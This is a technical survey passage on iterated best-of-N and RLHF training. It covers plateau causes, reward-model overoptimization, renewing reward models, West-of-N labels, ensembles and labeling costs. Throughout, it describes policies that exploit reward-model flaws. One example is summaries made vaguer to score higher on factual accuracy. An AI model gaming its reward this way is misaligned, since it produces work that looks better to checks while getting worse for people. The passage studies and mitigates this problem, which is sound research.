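Results from later stages of training are more relevant here. In *GTR-Turbo* (2025), a vision-language model learned a card game through reinforcement learning, and the average of its past checkpoints was stronger and more stable than the latest one. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) averaged the models from before and after reinforcement learning, which gave a better balance between reward and retained skills than a larger KL penalty did.

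None of these experiments used repeated best-of-N training. If the checkpoints from the last few rounds all exploit the same flaw in the reward model, their average will probably exploit it too. Including earlier checkpoints may reduce this exploitation, but it may also undo some of the real improvement, so the averaged model needs the same tests as any other candidate.

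## What restarts progress after a plateau

A stalled run can improve again once the developer supplies what it lacks, which may be good labels, useful prompts, varied samples or an effective way to train on the highest-scoring samples. Each shortage needs a different remedy.

| Cause of the plateau | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model errors | Proxy reward rises while human ratings stall or fall | New preference labels on the current policy's answers |
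| Exhausted prompts | Every sampled answer succeeds, or reward is much higher on training prompts than on held-out ones | New or harder prompts |
| Lost diversity | Pass@K falls at large K while accuracy holds up | More varied sampling |
| Low headroom | The best of N hardly beats the average, but larger samples still contain better answers | Larger N |
| Poor distillation | Headroom stays large while mean reward stays flat | A different training loss |

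### Remedies that keep the same reward model

**Harder prompts** help only if the policy sometimes succeeds on them. With right-or-wrong rewards and exact distillation, one round of best-of-8 raises a success rate p by

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p

Best-of-N selection gains the most, 65 percentage points, on prompts that the policy solves about 26% of the time. The gain is 10 points at a 90% success rate and 7 points at 1%. New prompts of the same difficulty can also help if the policy has overfitted to the old ones. Singh et al. and Chen et al. suspected overfitting in their runs, but neither group tested whether new prompts would help.

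**More varied sampling** usually means a higher temperature, which B-STaR adjusts before each round. A higher temperature also produces a larger share of poor answers. In the RAFT experiments, higher temperatures lowered the starting policy's best-of-8 reward, so the developer should check the quality of the winning answers as well as their variety.

**A larger N** helps, but the benefit grows slowly. If rewards follow a normal distribution, going from N = 8 to N = 64 raises headroom by 65% but requires eight times as many samples. The benefit is greater when successes are rare. On a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, the same increase in N makes sampling at least one correct answer about six times as likely.

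**A different loss** is the remedy that takes the least compute to test, because the developer can reuse the answers from the last round. BoNBoN's comparison of the best and worst answers works this way, but Sessa and colleagues' mixture of forward and backward KL needs new samples during training. If the new loss recovers more of the headroom from the same samples, distillation was contributing to the plateau.

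### Why more selection cannot repair the reward model

Under exact distillation, raising N and adding rounds both amount to picking the best of more answers with the same reward model. In the earlier example of the law from Gao and colleagues, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, true quality could rise by at most 1.25. Two rounds with N = 64 raise it by 1.24, but a third round reduces the total gain to 1.09. With N = 8, four rounds give exactly the same gain as two rounds with N = 64, and six rounds give the same gain as three.

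The maximum gain, α²/(4β), depends only on coefficients that describe how reliable the reward model remains under selection. More selection helps a run that has not yet reached this maximum, but raising the maximum requires a better reward model. If new data halved β to 0.1, for example, the maximum gain would double to 2.5. The bound from Aouad and colleagues has a similar ceiling, which only more comparisons can raise.

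### A short argument for renewing the reward model

Gao and colleagues estimate what a developer would gain by training several reward models in the course of a run, each on fresh human feedback. They start from their law for reinforcement learning, in which a policy at distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) has gained d(α − β log d) in gold reward. Suppose the developer divides this distance into k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each one. Every step gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

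d(α − β log d + β log k)

Renewal with k reward models adds βd log k to the gold reward, compared with using a single reward model. With β = 0.1 and d = 10, the second reward model adds 0.69, the third adds 0.41 and the fourth adds 0.29.

The argument depends on α and β being the same for every reward model and on the distances adding up. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail for very short steps, so k cannot grow without limit. Renewal also leaves the α term unchanged, so selection still rewards some answers for lucky errors.

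The formula does not transfer directly to best-of-N training. Under exact distillation, the KL divergence grows by a nearly constant amount per round, so its square root grows more and more slowly.

### Four iterations with renewed reward models

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested renewal in a simulation. The simulation used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of 52,000 instructions for studying methods that learn from human feedback. The policy was Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human annotators. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others.

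Each iteration had three steps.

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model chose the better one.
2. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, always starting from the same base model.
3. They trained a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very small KL penalty.

They ran four iterations of every method and compared different ways of carrying information from one iteration to the next:

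| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest comparisons only, a sample from all iterations, or all comparisons | Using all comparisons worked best |
| Reward | Latest reward model, mean or minimum of all models so far, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70 million parameters; mean and minimum improved markedly with 160 million |
| Starting policy | Supervised model, latest policy, or a mixture of the previous iteration's starting and final parameters | Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable |

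In the first iteration, gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth iteration, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergences, with every data option. The proxy and gold rewards also moved closer together. But the gains shrank after about three iterations, and some overoptimization remained after four.

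The experiment does not fully separate the benefit of fresh comparisons from that of additional ones. The reward model trained on all the data had 1,000 comparisons in the first iteration and 4,000 in the fourth, and the experiment had no control with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy. The best evidence for freshness is that training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, without using more data. However, this method had only four random seeds, while most others had eight.

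The gains may also be larger than a developer with more data would see. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Wolf and colleagues used different models, but they trained their first reward model on only half that many comparisons, which left a lot of room for improvement.

### Overoptimized policies are hard to recover

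Continuing from the latest policy gave the worst results. The policy overoptimized in the first two iterations, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. With the same sampling of preference data, restarting from the supervised model brought improvement in every iteration. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. When a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, training with a better reward model has few alternatives to reinforce.

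Mixing the old parameters was a compromise. These policies improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimized seeds did not recover.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' argument, in which each step continues from the last policy, but that argument divides a fixed distance into shorter steps. Each PPO stage here was long enough for the policy to overoptimize before the reward model was updated. A developer who wants to keep the latest policy should therefore update the reward model before quality falls.

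### Comparing whole distributions of rewards

Proxy and gold reward models can give similar average scores but score the best and worst answers differently. To detect this, Wolf and colleagues scored the same answers with both models and compared the two sets of scores using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ.

They first rescaled each set to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant does not change which policy is better. They then measured the similarity of two scores a and b with a function of the form

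k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / (2w²))

where w sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Equal scores have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k within the proxy scores + average k within the gold scores − 2 × average k between the two sets

Suppose the gold model gives half the answers +1 and the other half −1, while the proxy gives 80% of them +0.5 and 20% of them −2. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, even though the proxy gives more of the answers a positive score. With w = 1, the formula gives 0.69 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.54, or about 0.17, so it does detect the difference.

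In the experiments, the discrepancy fell during PPO training and then rose again at high KL divergences. The rise was fastest in the first iteration but occurred in all four, so the later reward models also became less reliable as the policy moved away from their training data.

MMD does not depend on which answer received which score. If a proxy ranked the answers in reverse order and the scores were symmetric around their mean, the MMD would be zero. A low MMD is therefore reassuring only if the average gold reward is also rising.

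### Using these results in best-of-N training

Wolf and colleagues trained with PPO, so applying their findings to best-of-N rounds is an inference. The advice to collect new comparisons and keep the old ones probably transfers, because it concerns the reward model's training data. Meta also updated its reward models while training Llama 2, but did not test how much this helped.

PPO can restart from the supervised model and still move the policy a long way in one iteration, but one round of best-of-N on the supervised model's own samples can at most match best-of-N sampling from that model. A developer can avoid this limit by sampling from the latest policy, choosing the best samples with the new reward model and fine-tuning the supervised model on them. Singh and colleagues did something similar, restarting from the base model in every round. The restart discards faults stored in the latest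 policy's parameters, but it may also lose some of the improvement if distillation is poor.

### Synthetic labels from the best and worst answers

In *West-of-N* (2024), Pace, Mallinson and colleagues tried to improve reward models without collecting more human labels. Their method samples N answers to a prompt, uses an existing preference model to pick the best and worst, and adds that pair to the training data for a new reward model.

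Extreme pairs are easier to label correctly. If the existing model's predicted preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N becomes very large, or at least 80% for ε = 0.1. The error bound has to hold for every possible pair, so the guarantee fails if the model badly overrates even a few rare answers.

The table compares several ways of making pairs on a summarization task, with N = 64 unless otherwise noted. The win rate is how often a separate preference model favored the new reward model's best-of-64 choice over a single answer from the supervised model.

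| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on held-out human comparisons | Win rate of its best-of-64 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two random answers (N = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Accuracy on old comparisons can be a misleading measure of a reward model. Adding pairs that each contain the best answer and a random one lowered that accuracy by 1.4 points but improved the answers the reward model chose.

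Pace and colleagues saw the same thing when they repeated the procedure. After reinforcement learning, they sampled new pairs from the latest policy, used the previous reward model to help label them, and trained another reward model. This reduced the accuracy gain on human comparisons but significantly improved the best-of-N choices. Most of those older comparisons involved answers that the policy was very unlikely to write, so the accuracy score mainly covered answers the reward model would no longer have to judge. A developer who relied on that score alone might have rejected the new reward model.

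The method can't correct an error that the existing model makes confidently. In the bread example, it would pair the polished answer about dry air with the answer that bread doesn't go stale faster in the fridge. The label would be correct, since people rated those answers 4 and 1. But the new model would learn nothing from this pair about the best answer, which people rated 9, and its preference for polished answers could grow stronger.

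When the number of training pairs is limited, a larger N has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that reward models trained on best-versus-worst pairs come close to the correct ranking as N grows, but this result assumes unlimited data. One likely drawback of a larger N is that extreme pairs contain little information about close decisions between good answers.

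### Do groups of reward models prevent overoptimization?

A developer can also combine several reward models, so that an answer needs more than one model's approval to win. The strongest support for this comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which compared three ways of combining five scores:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance penalty:** the average minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the score of answers the models disagree about.

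Groups of reward models improved final gold reward in best-of-n sampling by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, averaging the models' rewards still led to overoptimization, but the worst-case and variance rules did not. Four or five models gave most of the benefit, and these gains added to those from larger reward models and more data. With PPO, the worst-case and variance rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely.

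Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller gains from averaging reward models, and some failures persisted. On a summarization task with best-of-n selection, a single reward model had an average win rate of 85.3% against the supervised policy. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. But when they trained policies with reinforcement learning, averaging did not remove the biases that the reward models shared. Training for factual accuracy, for example, produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because every reward model gave higher scores to answers that made fewer specific claims.

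They attribute this to how such models extrapolate. Disagreement is a useful warning when the models' predictions about which answer is better are uncertain. Far from their training data, however, all the models can make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like certainty.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit with language models as judges. Using several judges instead of one made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

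These results are compatible because a group reduces errors that differ between its members but not errors they share. Groups therefore help slow overoptimization, but they are a weak substitute for new labels.

It is less clear how much ensembles of reward models help when a developer is already renewing the reward model. Wolf and colleagues found no clear advantage from combining the reward models from successive iterations when each had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of the models' scores worked almost as well by the fourth iteration as training a single reward model on all the comparisons.

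Bradley-Terry training does not set the overall level of a reward model's scores, and this matters for the worst-case rule. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, its score will usually be the minimum, so it alone will usually determine the result. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the scores for each pair centered near zero.

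*UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that need less computation, such as several scoring layers on one shared model or a single model with averaged parameters. Sharing more of the model saves more computation but probably also makes the errors more alike.

### What each remedy costs

The table assumes rounds with 2,048 prompts and N = 8, and three minutes of human time per comparison.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Main limit |
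|---|---|---|
| Different loss | One more fine-tuning run, sometimes with new samples | Cannot add better answers to the pool |
| Higher temperature | Trial samples at several settings | Produces more poor answers |
| N = 64 | 131,072 answers per round instead of 16,384 | Headroom grows slowly, and reward errors remain |
| New prompts | Collecting them, plus reference answers if a program checks the results | The policy must sometimes succeed |
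| Five reward models | Training all five and scoring every answer five times | Shared errors remain |
| West-of-N | Dozens of samples per prompt and a new reward model | Inherits the old model's confident errors |
| 1,000 new labels | 50 hours of human time and a new reward model | Gains shrink with each renewal |

Sampling from small models takes little compute. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generating and scoring 12.5 million answers from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. At that rate, a round with N = 64 would take about seven hours. The compute needed rises with model size and answer length, but the developer can predict it, whereas human labels also require recruiting and checking annotators.

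Larger gains from more labels look extremely expensive under the law from Aouad and colleagues. When the number of comparisons M is the limit, the achievable gain grows like √log M. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to the fourth power. A developer with 100,000 comparisons would need 10^20 to double the gain and about 1.1 million to increase it by 10%. These rough figures leave out the overlap between prompts and the constant term in the fitted curves, but no plausible correction would make doubling affordable.

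The law assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing their rewards. Labeling the current policy's answers breaks this assumption, because earlier labels have already shaped the policy. The theoretical model also treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so finding one good answer doesn't help the developer find others. But a real policy can learn from good answers and produce similar ones. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work.

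The advantage could be large. In the earlier example, only about 240 of the answers in the 90,000 comparisons ranked as high as the better half of the policy's output after three perfect rounds. Another 1,000 comparisons between answers from that later policy would include about 1,000 answers of that rank. Getting as many from the starting policy would take about 370,000 comparisons.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched a conventional run that used 200,000. They extrapolate that the reduction in labels would reach 1,000-fold at one million labels.

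The tenfold saving came partly from using current samples and partly from using estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. Earlier online methods eventually collapsed despite fresh labels, and adding a small positive constant to the training signal prevented this. The labels came from a larger reward model that was also used to evaluate the final policies, so the saving with human annotators may be different.

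Theory also supports choosing comparisons carefully. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) choose new comparisons to reduce uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified setting with a fixed set of possible answers, and with one choice of their method's main parameter, the total shortfall from the best policy after T comparisons grows like T^(2/3). The average shortfall per comparison therefore falls like T^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many comparisons. This average shortfall is a different quantity from the gain in the √log M law, but the result suggests that the law's fourth-power requirement is not a general limit on learning from preferences.
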